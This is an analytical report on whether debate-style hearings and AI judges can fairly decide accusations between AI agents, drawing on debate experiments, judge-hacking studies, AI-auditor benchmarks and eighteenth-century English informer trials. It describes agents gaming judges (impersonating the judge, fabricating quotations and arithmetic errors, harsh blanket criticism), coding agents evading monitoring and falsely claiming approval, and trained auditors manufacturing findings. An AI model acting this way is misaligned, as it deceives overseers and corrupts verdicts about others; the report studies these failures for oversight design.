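People's explanations for their verdicts are more useful. Those who focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for those who focused on other things, such as motive or opportunity. Physical evidence may have been easier to use in some stories than in others, so this doesn't prove that pointing judges towards it would help. But the officer could easily try it by starting with the bid log and the fuel invoices, and leaving the question of who had a reason to fix prices until later.

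### Who changes their mind after a debate?

Carro and colleagues ran their own experiment, and its results were more favorable to human judges. They wrote questions about ten scientific and technological developments that few people know well, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Each person chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. About half started with a correct general belief about the topic and about half with a mistaken one. Someone who thinks supersonic airliners never existed, for example, is likely to misjudge a claim about how the United States regulated them.

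Reading a debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. In consultancy, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be due to chance.

The contrast is less decisive than it looks, because the debate group started with more wrong answers and so had more room to improve. The groups finished nine points apart, a gap that could also be chance with only about 90 people in one group and 80 in the other. Two further groups read debates before discussing them, and their accuracy rose by 11 and 4 points. Neither rise was statistically significant, but accuracy rose in all three debate groups, which is somewhat reassuring.

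Carro and colleagues also gave the debates to language models that were weaker than the debaters.

| Judge | Right before the debate | Right after the debate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the changes for people, GPT-5.2 and Gemma are statistically significant. The models improved less than people did, but all except Gemma still finished far ahead of people. The models had probably seen many of the answers in training, so a debate could add little to what they knew and might lead them to abandon a correct answer. A model judging what happened in a chat room has no such prior knowledge. These results are therefore better evidence of whether arguments can change a judge's existing belief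 than of whether they can inform a judge that doesn't know the answer.

A belief was hard to change when it came from the judge's instructions. Carro and colleagues told some model judges to hold a mistaken view of the topic. Claude Sonnet 4 was then right 13% of the time before the debate and 8% after it, while Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 4% to 20%. The instructions asked the judge to answer from its assigned perspective but to revise it if the debate gave strong enough reasons, so a judge that didn't change its answer may have been answering from that perspective as told. Even so, a company should be careful about what its judge model reads before a hearing. A line in its instructions saying that the accused has colluded before might influence it more than anything the accused says.

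*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) describes experiments in which language models tried to change people's answers in conversation. When people weren't confident in their answer, the models persuaded them of falsehoods as easily as of truths. The models had relatively less success with falsehoods when people were already confident in the truth. But confidence was a poor sign of being right, since 45% of the answers people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong. The result for unsure people is the most relevant here, because the officer usually starts a hearing unsure. However, these were conversations rather than debates, and an opponent might have changed the result.

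A judge's confidence may be a better sign of accuracy after hearing both sides. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, people who were at least 85% confident after a debate were right 75% of the time, compared with 61% overall. People were that confident in only about a quarter of their judgements. This gives the officer another reason to leave a charge undecided if she is still unsure after the hearing.

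### Does accusing someone make the accuser look innocent?

A judge may react to the mere fact that one agent has accused another. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Do LLMs Trust the Accuser or the Accusation?* using Werewolf, a party game in which a few players secretly belong to the wolf team and the rest, on the village team, don't know who the wolves are. At night the wolves choose a victim. By day the survivors discuss who the wolves might be and vote somebody out, so wolves have a good reason to accuse villagers. In this version, seven AI agents played as two wolves, three ordinary villagers, a seer who can look up a player's role, and a doctor who can protect a player at night.

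From 200 games, Yang and colleagues collected 1,224 messages in which one player voiced suspicion of another or accused it outright. They put a different model in the position of a listening village-team player. The model read the game so far and rated both the accuser and the target from −3 (strongly village) to +3 (strongly wolf). After reading the message, it said how far each rating should move, again on a scale from −3 to +3. They tested 40 configurations of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with 1 billion to 120 billion parameters.

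A direct accusation raised suspicion of the target by 0.98 on average when a villager made it and by 0.74 when a wolf did. It also made the accuser look more innocent, by 0.51 for a villager and 0.34 for a wolf. Wolves therefore usually benefited from accusing somebody.

How much it gained depended on how the listening model already rated it. The next table shows how far the target's rating moved when the accuser was a wolf. The last column comes from a smaller test of six leading closed models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

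| Listener's view of the wolf | Up to 4 billion parameters | 30 billion or more | Leading closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted | +0.72 | +1.00 | +0.81 |
| Neutral | +0.50 | +0.60 | +0.05 |
| Distrusted | +0.30 | −0.12 | −0.62 |

Larger models were better at resisting an accuser they already distrusted, and the closed models took such an accuser's claim as a sign that the target was innocent. The closed models were also better at spotting wolves before the accusation. On average, a wolf that accused somebody outright made these models more suspicious only of itself. But a wolf they trusted could still make them suspect its target.

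Yang and colleagues treat this as a failure to allow for the chance that a trusted accuser is mistaken or lying, but it may be partly reasonable. A villager who knows nothing yet should give each of the other six players a one-in-three chance of being a wolf. Suppose villagers' accusations are right half the time, and wolves accuse their partner only 5% of the time. If the listener is 80% sure that the accuser is a villager, the chance that the target is a wolf rises to 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.05, or 41%. If it is only 30% sure, the chance falls to 18.5%. So a sensible listener suspects the target more when it trusts the accuser and less when it doesn't, as the leading models did. The smallest models suspected the target more in both cases.

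The open-weight models reacted almost identically to trusted villagers and trusted wolves, with shifts of 0.94 and 0.96. They found nothing in the messages that distinguished the wolves, but no listener could do better if a wolf's message reads just like a villager's. The result doesn't show whether a shift of nearly one step was too large. The models also came to see accusers as more innocent, which is harder to defend, because making an accusation is no evidence of innocence when wolves accuse people as freely as villagers do.

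An informant could exploit this by reporting several small violations that are easy to confirm, then inventing a large one once the officer trusts it. Distrust can also protect a guilty agent. When a villager whom the leading models distrusted voiced a suspicion or accusation, the target's rating fell by 0.46. Even a true charge might therefore help the accused agent if it comes from an informant with a bad record. An informant's past accuracy is useful evidence, but the officer should ask whether its earlier reports were as hard to check as the present one.

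These models gave their ratings before the target had replied, and they were playing for a team, whereas a judge should be impartial. The experiment is therefore better evidence about a judge's opinion before the hearing than after it.

### Is it harder to argue for something you don't believe?

To test whether lying is harder than refuting a lie, most experiments assign one debater the wrong answer, but that debater may think the answer is right. An earlier paper, *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025), first established what four models believed. The researchers asked each model moral and other contested questions several times, in different words, and kept the 145 on which each model's answers were consistent. The models then debated those questions with a weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, as judge. All four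 were more likely to win when they argued for their own view.

This could be because models are bad at lying, or the judge may have already agreed with what they believed. The judge chose the same side of a question in about 85% of debates, whichever model argued for it. If models trained on similar data tend to hold similar views, a debater that argues for what it believes is usually arguing for what the judge believes too. The quality of the arguments supports this second explanation. Carro and colleagues showed GPT-5 pairs of arguments by the same model without saying which one the model believed. GPT-5 generally found the arguments against the model's own belief clearer and more relevant. If the better arguments were losing, something other than the arguments probably decided the debates.

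Even if belief does make an agent more persuasive, it would help any sincere agent, including one that is wrong. An informant that mistakes a made-up conversation for a memory would have this advantage, while an honest one that only inferred the deal from the bids, and has doubts about it, might not.

When Carro and colleagues told a model that the judge was likely to disagree with it, the model often chose to defend the judge's view instead of its own. An informant that can choose whom to accuse could likewise pick the agent the officer already suspects.

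Speaking order also affected this judge, but in the opposite direction from Liu and colleagues' result. When the debaters took turns, the model judge clearly favoured the second speaker. A company that finds a fair speaking order for its judge model therefore can't assume the same order is fair for its officer.

### What happens when agents learn what the judge rewards?

The debaters in these last experiments had not trained against the judge they faced. Such training lets an agent discover the judge's predictable errors and win by exploiting them, which researchers call judge hacking.

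Wells and colleagues (2026) trained copies of a model to debate competition mathematics problems. A proposer wrote a solution, a critic responded to it, and a weaker model judged whether to accept it. The critic always did better if the judge rejected the solution. As training went on, the proposer's solutions became more accurate, but the judge's verdicts became much less accurate, mainly because the judge rejected more and more correct solutions.

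The critic learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotive language. When it had two turns, it also learned to call the solution correct in the first and attack it in the second, after the proposer's last chance to reply. The same tactics also swayed a stronger judge, but more slowly. These early results come from a single run of each design, but the critic's behaviour is what one would expect given its rewards.

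Wells and colleagues wanted better solutions, so they could tolerate some bad verdicts, but the purpose of a hearing is to reach a correct verdict. A company that rewards an informant for every upheld charge gives it the same incentive this critic had. Elasky and colleagues' critics, which could also win by agreeing, objected to correct solutions much less often. Wells and colleagues suggest heavily penalizing a critic when the proposer can show that its criticism is spurious, but the accused in the chat room case couldn't show that.

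A judge that can't reason through a case for itself is especially easy to sway. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) weakened a judge by turning off its written reasoning and limiting its answer to fewer than fifty words. They found that the critic could easily persuade it.

An agent can exploit a judge without any training by writing many versions of an argument, trying them on a copy of the judge and submitting the one that does best. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, found that selecting answers this way reproduced the judge hacking seen in training, both in programming and in competition mathematics. If each version of a false charge had a 10% chance of convincing the judge, independently of the others, an informant that could try twenty versions would have an 88% chance of finding one that works. The true figure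 would be lower because the versions would be similar, but a company should still keep its agents from practising on the model that will judge them.

Zhou also shows that the gap between how good the answers look to the judge and how good they are can't exceed 1 minus their accuracy. If 95% of the charges that reach the officer are true, she can overestimate the share of true charges by at most five percentage points. If half are false, she could overestimate it by as much as 50 points. A judge that performs well while informants are mostly honest may therefore do badly once some of them start to lie.

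A more capable judge model doesn't always solve the problem. *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (2026) compares an expensive judge with a cheaper one. On a task about time intervals, the cheaper judge found a correct solution in all three attempts and resisted attempts to game it. The expensive judge succeeded only once in three attempts, and it praised a bug that matched its own misunderstanding of intervals that touch. One defence is to have the judge commit to its own answer first, but this backfired on a task that neither judge could solve. Three attempts per task is very little evidence. But the test costs only pennies, and a company could run a similar one by giving its judge old cases with known outcomes. Such cases usually left good records, so passing the test wouldn't show that the judge can handle a chat room with no log.

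### Would a jury help?

An agent that knows when a judge is likely to be wrong can win by exploiting her errors, even if they are rare. In *Judge Hacking in Recursive Debate Protocols* (2026), Voudouris and colleagues analyse debates that keep narrowing to a smaller claim. According to Carro and colleagues, Voudouris's team shows that systematic errors by the judge could let a dishonest debater win, and argues that a diverse jury might reduce the risk.

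Suppose the officer misjudges 5% of claims. If the agents argued about a claim chosen at random, she would be wrong 5% of the time. But if a dishonest agent could steer the dispute towards any of twenty claims and knew which ones she would misjudge, its chance of finding at least one to exploit would be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Three judges who each misjudge 5% of claims, independently of one another, and decide by majority would be wrong about a given claim only 0.7% of the time, and the agent's chance would fall to about 14%. If the three judges were copies of one model and made the same mistakes, the agent's chance would stay at 64%.

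Carro and colleagues' results fit this reasoning fairly well. When they combined people's separate answers into group votes, reading a debate raised the groups' accuracy from 43.1% to 62.5%. When they gave confident people more weight, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Letting people discuss the debate afterwards did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it.

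Voting did not significantly help panels of Claude Sonnet 4 copies, and discussion could make them worse. Carro and colleagues had some judges start with a correct belief about the topic and others with a mistaken one. In panels of three, a judge in the minority was more likely to abandon a right answer (25.8%) than a wrong one (17.7%). When the panel had to reach a consensus, accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0% during the discussion.

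Mixed panels did better. In panels of seven judges drawn from several models, discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%, and judges in the minority gave up wrong answers more readily than right ones. These judges also had different invented backgrounds, so it isn't clear which kind of variety helped. A company that wants a jury should at least use different models and collect each one's verdict before any sees another's. But Carro and colleagues' debaters weren't trying to exploit their judges, so nobody yet knows how well such a jury would resist an agent that was.

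### Why do the results differ?

Hidden information can't fully explain the good results. Neither Khan and colleagues' judges nor Liu and colleagues' judges had read the stories they were judging, yet Liu and colleagues' judges, who were given detective stories, did little better than chance. A more likely explanation is that the questions differed. A question about what happened in a story often has an answer somewhere in the text, and an honest debater can point to it. With a detective story, both debaters have the same facts and argue over what they mean, and a good mystery writer makes those facts seem to fit the wrong person.

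This would also help explain why people improved in Carro and colleagues' experiment. Whether supersonic airliners ever flew is a factual question, and an agent defending the truth can mention routes, airlines and dates that its opponent has to explain away. The models could already get most of these facts right, so they had less room to improve. But the experiments differ in many other ways, including the age of the models and the skill of the debaters, and nobody has varied only the type of question.

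Kenton and colleagues' results suggest that debate works best when the gap in ability between the judge and the debaters is moderate, because a judge close to the debaters' level learns little from them and one far below it can't follow the arguments. Carro and colleagues see a similar pattern among their model judges. People don't fit the pattern well, because they benefited most even though the gap between them and the debaters was presumably the largest.

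In the bidding case, if the agents disagree about what fuel cost in March, the better speaker has little advantage because the other can produce an invoice. The dispute over what "the floor" meant is closer to a detective story. Both agents accept the wording, so the officer could easily prefer whichever explanation sounds more professional. The dispute about the chat room is closest to Werewolf, because the officer has only an accusation, a denial and her opinion of the two agents. If she believes the informant, it will probably be because she already trusted it.

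## Does it help to let the accused answer?

A company could shorten a hearing by having the officer read the charge, check what she can and give a verdict without questioning the accused. Running the same dispute with and without a reply would show what is lost, and three teams have done this. Their disputes were about whether a piece of work was correct, so the accused was an agent defending its own solution, and its reply could point to something the judge could read.

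### Google DeepMind's training study

Rewarding a model for convincing a weaker judge model often leads to judge hacking. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and their colleagues at Google DeepMind examined whether adding an opponent would help.

An agent, Alice, solves a competition mathematics problem. In the first version, a judge reads the solution and decides whether the final answer is correct. In the second, another agent, Bob, attacks the solution before the judge decides. In the third, Alice also replies to Bob. Alice corresponds to the accused and Bob to the informant, so comparing the second and third versions measures the value of the accused's reply.

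Alice and Bob were the same model, similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash, which learned both roles at once. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed the same throughout. Working alone, the judge could solve about 66% of the problems. Alice started slightly below that and soon overtook it. The judge voted eight times on each solution, and the votes set constant-sum payoffs. Alice received the share of votes that went to her, *r*, and Bob received 1 − *r*. For example, six votes for Alice gave her 0.75 and Bob 0.25.

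The researchers knew the right answers but kept them out of the training, and used them only to check how well the judge was doing. Plain accuracy can flatter a judge that approves almost everything, so they used the Matthews correlation coefficient:

MCC = (*TP* × *TN* − *FP* × *FN*) / √((*TP* + *FP*)(*TP* + *FN*)(*TN* + *FP*)(*TN* + *FN*)).

Here *TP* is the number of correct solutions the judge accepts, *FN* the number of correct ones it rejects, *TN* the number of wrong ones it rejects and *FP* the number of wrong ones it accepts. A perfect judge has an MCC of 1, and one that guesses has an MCC of about 0. Suppose 70 of 100 solutions are correct, and the judge accepts 65 of those and 20 of the 30 wrong ones. It is right 75% of the time, but its MCC is only 0.34 because it accepts most of the wrong solutions.

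Without Bob, Alice learned to fool the judge. Its reward kept rising, but its accuracy peaked and then fell. It began to insert comments that impersonated the judge, and by 30% of the way through training it was impersonating someone in about 90% of its solutions. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500.

With Bob, the judge's MCC held steady for much longer, and Alice's accuracy levelled off instead of falling. Alice's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without Bob and 77.3% when the researchers trained Alice directly on the right answers. Bob therefore recovered (74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6), or about 45%, of the accuracy that the company loses by relying on a weak judge. The two-point gain is small, and the researchers concede that their statistics make it look more certain than it is. They care more that Bob prevented the later decline, since a company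 without the right answers can't tell when to stop training.

### What the reply added

All of that came from adding a critic. In preliminary experiments with the same judge, letting Alice reply brought no further advantage.

The reply did help when the researchers weakened the judge by removing its written reasoning. This judge held up best when Alice could reply, less well when Bob had the last word, and worst when there was no Bob. Alice's accuracy followed the same order. Alice became almost as accurate when trained against the weakened judge with a reply as when trained against the standard judge without a reply.

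Alice's replies were not very good. They used bold type, capitals and accusations against Bob. In the version without a reply, Bob had routinely swayed the weakened judge by making up quotations from Alice's solution or claiming that Alice had misread the question. Once Alice could reply, the judge went back to looking at the mathematics. A reply may help partly by reminding the judge that somebody disputes the charge, so that it checks for itself. If so, an officer who was going to check the fuel invoices anyway would gain less from hearing the accused.

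An agent can also know the truth and fail to convince the judge of it. In another experiment, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues rewarded Bob for bringing the judge to the correct verdict, whichever that was. Bob could learn to tell correct solutions from wrong ones, but it learned to convince the judge only slowly. The researchers suspect that the judge was too hard to persuade or that its votes were too noisy to learn from. An innocent accused agent may have the same difficulty.

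### An informant with no word limit

In early runs, Bob's critiques had no word limit. They grew longer and longer, and because the judge simply favoured length, Bob won on almost all the problems and Alice's accuracy collapsed. The researchers then set limits of 50, 100 or 150 words and penalised Bob for exceeding them. This made training stable, although at 150 words Bob became more aggressive and occasionally dominated.

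An informant that can write without limit could likewise persuade the officer by the length of its report. If it wrote forty pages on the accused's bids, the accused agent would need even more space to answer each page. Bob also has the advantage of seeing Alice's whole solution before choosing what to attack, while Alice has to write one that will survive any attack. An informant can similarly search months of the accused's conduct for whatever looks worst.

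The officer could therefore limit the charge and the reply to 150 words each, plus records she can check. The researchers warn that a limit can stop a critic from explaining a subtle error. In the bidding case, 150 words would be enough to quote the message and list the bids, but perhaps not to explain why fuel costs can't account for the bids. The officer could allow more words on any point she asks about.

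Telling Bob to be honest made no difference to the behaviour it learned, because the payoffs stayed the same. One prompt asked it to act as an honest broker, confirming correct solutions and criticising only serious flaws, while another asked it to make the best case against Alice. Early in training, Bob often conceded that a solution was correct, but by the end it rarely did.

### Replies without training

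The evidence is weaker for hearings held only to reach a correct verdict, not to train the agents. Removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference to the judge in Elasky and colleagues' debates.

But an innocent agent's reply can prevent a wrongful verdict only if its critic has made a false charge, which critics seldom did. In the larger Qwen pairing, 3.5% of debates contained a false objection. If the judge would have believed all of these objections, and replies had defeated every one, overall accuracy would have risen by 3.5 points. Replies would have many more chances to prevent wrongful verdicts in a hearing where most charges are false, but nobody has tested one.

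*Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization* (2026), by the research group Arcadia Alignment, falls between training and ordinary use. The team had the agents write many versions of each speech and favoured the versions that a judge scored highest. This imitates the pressure of training without training the agents, at a much lower cost. For each problem, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 replies to each critique, which came to more than 52,000 texts and cost about $500. A weaker model, Qwen3.6-35B, was the main judge. The 28 problems were programming tasks, grid puzzles and proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step.

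Adding a critic generally made the selected solutions more accurate. Letting the accused agent reply raised accuracy further on the programming tasks and the puzzles. On the Lean proofs, replies lowered accuracy and made the judge more likely to accept the solution, so they helped the agent defend its work whether or not it was right. Picking the most effective critiques and replies had no measurable effect on accuracy.

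On programming and puzzles, debate helped more than giving the solver an equal amount of extra thinking, so the extra text doesn't fully explain the benefits. On the Lean proofs, extra thinking did better than debate.

Arcadia's judge had to decide in a single word without any reasoning, which makes it more like DeepMind's weakened judge than its standard one. The three studies together suggest that a reply is most useful to a judge that can't check the charge itself. That is a guess, because the studies also differ in their tasks, models and measures. Arcadia's agents had no private reasoning either. Its critics often raised and dropped several supposed flaws before finding a real one, and by then the judge was less likely to believe them. A critic that could reason privately first might be harder to answer.

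### Why training can change the result

In a single hearing, a reply can change only one verdict, but in training the verdict is also a reward that shapes what the agents write next time. Suppose the judge slightly favours long charges, and this changes 2% of its verdicts. An experiment that only compared verdicts would hardly detect this. But an agent trained on those verdicts gets slightly more reward for writing longer charges, and after thousands of rounds it may always write long ones. Similarly, a reply that makes a trick fail slightly more often has just as small an effect on any one verdict, but over time it may lead the agent to stop using the trick.

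The training studies also have a different aim from a hearing. In a post about *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, the researchers say they keep only Alice's first solution. They compare Bob to a highly motivated defence lawyer and accept that Bob may lie as long as Alice's solutions improve. When they instructed Bob to mislead the weakened judge, it invented arithmetic errors and the judge believed it. Training never corrected this, yet Alice's accuracy improved about as much as with an ordinary Bob. That is a success if the goal is good mathematics, but in a hearing each of those errors could lead to a wrongful verdict.

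Training with a critic doesn't always keep the judge reliable either, since verdicts got worse in similar experiments by Wells and colleagues. The DeepMind team points out that those agents had almost mastered their easier problems before training began, and thinks this is why Wells and colleagues handicapped them by cutting their reasoning short. It is unclear whether that difference explains the worse verdicts.

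A company gets the benefits of training only if its agents learn from the verdicts. If the transport firms start each month with fresh copies that retain nothing from earlier hearings, the prospect of a reply won't deter an informant from lying. The DeepMind team suggests catching bad behaviour in use by first training agents in debate, then running a full debate from time to time.

### How many upheld charges are true?

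The value of a reply also depends on how many charges are false to begin with. Suppose informants bring 1,000 charges, of which 30% are true, and the judge upholds 80% of the true charges and 20% of the false ones. The judge then upholds 240 true charges and 140 false ones. Only 63% of these 380 charges are true, even though the judge decides 80% of each kind correctly.

In general, if a share *b* of charges is true, and the hearing upholds a share *t* of the true ones and *f* of the false ones, the share of upheld charges that are true is

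*bt* / (*bt* + (1 − *b*)*f*).

Upholding false charges lowers the 63% figure more than rejecting true ones does, because more of the charges are false. If the hearing upheld every true charge, the figure would rise only to 68%. If it upheld 10% of false charges instead of 20%, the figure would rise to 77%.

Whether the accused's reply helps depends on how many charges are true and how bad a missed guilty agent is compared with a wrongful verdict. Suppose 300 of 1,000 charges are true. Without a reply, the judge would uphold 85% of the true charges and 40% of the false ones, and with a reply, 80% and 20%. The reply then causes the company to miss 15 more guilty agents but clears 140 more innocent ones, so it is worth allowing unless a miss is more than about nine times as bad as a wrongful verdict. If 900 of the charges were true, the same reply would clear 45 more guilty agents and 20 more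 innocent ones, and it would be worth allowing only if a wrongful verdict were more than 2.25 times as bad as a miss. Nobody has measured these rates for a real hearing.

The company can also raise the burden of proof, so that the informant loses unless its evidence is strong. This spares more innocent agents but also lets more guilty ones go. In the next table, 80% of true charges and 20% of false ones are upheld under the ordinary burden, compared with 60% and 5% under the heavy burden.

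| Share of charges that are true | Upheld per 1,000, ordinary burden | Share of those that are right | Upheld per 1,000, heavy burden | Share of those that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 212 | 8% | 61 | 20% |
| 10% | 260 | 31% | 105 | 57% |
| 30% | 380 | 63% | 215 | 84% |
| 70% | 620 | 90% | 435 | 97% |
| 90% | 740 | 97% | 545 | 99% |

When 30% of charges are true, the heavy burden lets 60 more guilty agents go and spares 105 innocent ones. When 90% are true, it lets 180 more guilty agents go and spares 15 innocent ones. A company should therefore demand more evidence from informants whose charges are usually false. An officer who upholds a charge only when *p* is greater than *W* / (*W* + *M*) does this automatically if her estimate of *p* accounts for how often such charges are true.

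She may have little idea how often that is. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) studied 8,600 real sessions with coding agents and found severe cases of evading monitoring in about 2% of them and of overstating success in about another 2%. Some agents falsely claimed that a review agent had approved their work. But informants don't pick sessions at random, so these rates may not hold for the sessions they report. In Elasky and colleagues' debates, between 67% and 97% of objections were correct, but an informant rewarded for each conviction would probably be right less often.

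### False alarms from AI auditors

Companies already use models to search agents' logs for misconduct, and each alarm is in effect an accusation. METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, built a dataset called MALT to test these auditing models. It contains 10,919 records of agents at work, some of which show reward hacking (cheating on the task) or sandbagging (deliberately doing badly). The best auditors caught 80–90% of the misconduct at a threshold that raised false alarms on 5% of innocent records.

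In the hand-checked part of MALT, 1,676 records showed misconduct or other unwanted behaviour and 1,014 were innocent. If an auditor catches 85% of the bad records and wrongly flags 5% of the innocent ones, about 97% of its flags are correct on that mixture. If only 2% of records show misconduct, about 26% of the same auditor's flags are correct. METR warns that the proportions in MALT don't show how common misconduct is.

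*How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) repeated METR's test with newer auditors, including GPT-6 Astra and Opus 4.8. At the same 5% false-alarm rate, the strongest auditors caught nearly all the reward hacking and about 80% of the sandbagging. They raised more false alarms when they tried harder to catch every real case. OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms* puts the ratio at 3,000 false alarms to 2,000 real catches, which would make 40% of the alarms correct. At a 5% false-alarm rate, one would expect roughly that result if 3–4% of the logs contained misconduct.

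Real misconduct may be harder to spot than the sandbagging in MALT, most of which came from models that METR had told to sandbag. METR says these examples are often obvious. Weaker auditors also produce much worse figures. Shenoy, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research*, calculate that if 1% of projects involved sabotage, only about 1.6% of the audits their human auditors flagged would be of sabotaged projects.

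Hall and Thompson conclude that these auditors are very useful for estimating how common misconduct is, but don't look feasible where it is very important to catch nearly every case. Hearings could narrow down the alarms. If 2,000 of 5,000 alarms are correct, and hearings uphold 80% of the correct alarms and 20% of the false ones, they uphold 1,600 correct alarms and 600 false ones, so about 73% of the upheld alarms are correct.

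That calculation assumes that the judge doesn't repeat the auditor's mistakes. If both read the same incomplete log, a record that misled the auditor will probably mislead the judge too. The accused's reply can help if it adds something from outside the log, such as the ticket explaining why somebody removed three tests. But a judge can believe the accused too readily. When METR investigated a hack by a swarm of agents, it used GPT-5.6 Sol to read their records and found that the model often uncritically adopted the view of the agent it was reviewing.

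A company can also reduce false charges by changing how it trains informants. Rosu and Wang (2026), in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to investigate other models. When rewarded simply for alarming findings, or for finding behaviour the researchers had planted, it learned to manufacture alarming findings or to state conclusions it hadn't established. It improved when a judge compared two investigations of the same model and chose the better one. To keep false positives low, they also had to include models with nothing planted in them, which made up half the training in their best version.

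### When is "undecided" the better verdict?

Suppose again that condemning an innocent agent or dismissing a true charge costs £50,000, and that an investigation costs £5,000 and finds the answer. When 30% of charges are true, the ordinary hearing would uphold 380 of 1,000. Acting on all 380 would condemn 140 innocent agents, at a cost of £7 million. Investigating them all would cost £1.9 million, so the officer should leave them undecided until the investigator reports. The other 620 charges include 60 true ones. Dismissing all 620 would cost £3 million, slightly less than the £3.1 million needed to investigate them, so she should dismiss them.

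If 90% of charges were true, the hearing would uphold 740, of which only 20 would be wrong. Acting on those verdicts at once would cost £1 million in mistakes, while investigating them first would cost £3.7 million, so she should act at once. She should also act at once in the original case if each investigation cost £20,000, since the 380 investigations would cost £7.6 million.

The officer can save money by investigating only the charges she is least sure about. *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (2026) gives a method for deciding, case by case, which of an AI system's decisions an expert should review. In the long run, it keeps the share of errors that escape review to about a chosen limit, even if the system's confidence scores are poor. The method assumes that the expert is always right and that every review costs the same. An engineer who can rerun a program comes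 close to always being right, but an investigator who has to ask the accused and the informant what they said in an unlogged chat room doesn't.

Leaving a charge undecided may also hurt training. When Kenton, Janzer and colleagues allowed draws between Alice and Bob, Alice did no better than she did without a critic, and possibly worse. This is another reason to withhold the point until the investigator reports.

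Sometimes the investigator won't find an answer. Upholding a charge that is 63% likely to be true has an expected cost of about £18,400. If a failed investigation leaves the officer no better informed, spending £5,000 on one makes sense only if it has at least a 27% chance of success. That chance may be close to zero if nobody kept a record of the chat room. The officer then has to uphold or dismiss the charge on the evidence she already has. If both mistakes cost the same, she should uphold it, and more than a third of the agents she condemns on evidence like this will be innocent.

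## What do human trials show about cross-examining informers?

English criminal courts once decided many cases on the word of people who stood to gain from a conviction. Some were thief-takers, who caught suspected criminals for the reward. Others were accomplices who testified against their partners to escape trial. Both sometimes invented charges, and both resemble an AI informant that is rewarded for every upheld charge. Judges eventually let defence lawyers question these witnesses, which left a long record of cross-examination used against fabricated charges.

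### How English judges came to allow it

In seventeenth-century England, a person accused of a felony could have a lawyer argue points of law, but not question witnesses or address the jury. Larson's *The Origins of Adversary Criminal Trial in America* (2023) describes the typical trial as a rambling argument between the accused and the accuser, who was usually the victim. The legal writer William Hawkins defended these limits on lawyers in 1721, arguing that an honest defence took no skill and that guilty people's speech and manner would often give them away if no lawyer spoke for them.

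This worked tolerably while most defendants had been caught in the act and had little to say. But from 1692 Parliament offered rewards for convicting serious criminals. Convicting a highway robber, whether or not he was guilty, could earn £40 by statute and at times another £100 by royal proclamation. *Blood money and the bloody code* (Clayton and Shoemaker, 2022) finds that these rewards led to more prosecutions, more full guilty verdicts and more death sentences.

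*The Prosecutorial Origins of Defence Counsel in the Eighteenth Century* (Langbein, 1999) dates the judges' decision to admit defence lawyers to the 1730s. *Criminal trial procedure in eighteenth-century England* (Lemmings, 2005) sets out Langbein's later explanation, which is that thief-takers and crooked solicitors had invented evidence and coached witnesses, and magistrates were giving gang members immunity in return for testimony. In May 1732, a court convicted the informer John Waller of perjury for falsely accusing a man of highway robbery, and a mob killed Waller in the pillory. According to London Lives, a history of crime and poverty in the city, his case was one of two such scandals that year, and they strongly influenced the judges' decision.

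For about a century before 1836, defence lawyers in English felony trials could cross-examine witnesses but could not speak to the jury about the facts. A lawyer who thought a witness was lying for money had to get that across in his questions.

Langbein's account of the judges' motive is conjecture. Larson shows that some American colonies admitted defence lawyers earlier, beginning with Pennsylvania in 1701, and he links the change to the rise of lawyers as public prosecutors. In both England and America, though, the accusing side had gained an advantage that an unaided defendant couldn't match. An accused agent that has to question its accuser is in the same position as Hawkins's defendant. If the informant is a much stronger model, the company may need to give the accused an equally strong model to ask the questions.

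### What the lawyers' questions achieved

Few defendants hired lawyers until the autumn of 1744, when Londoners panicked about a group of robbers known as the Black Boy Alley gang. The authorities raised the rewards, and highway robbery charges at the Old Bailey, London's main criminal court, rose from about 2 to 18 per session. By December, 42 people, at least half of them thief-takers or constables, had shared £1,400 for convicting supposed members of the gang.

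Defence lawyers attacked accusers' motives. One asked a woman whether she was prosecuting for the sake of "the great reward", and another asked a victim whether somebody had sent her out to be robbed. London Lives counts 20 highway robbery trials between 1744 and 1748 in which the defendant clearly had a lawyer. Juries acquitted in 14 of them, or 70%, compared with 42% of trials without a lawyer.

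That is a large difference, but it doesn't show that verdicts became more accurate. Twenty trials is a small number, and defendants with a good case may have been more willing to pay for a lawyer. No one knows how many of those acquitted were innocent. If 30 of every 100 defendants were innocent and 70 were acquitted, at least 40 of those acquitted would be guilty.

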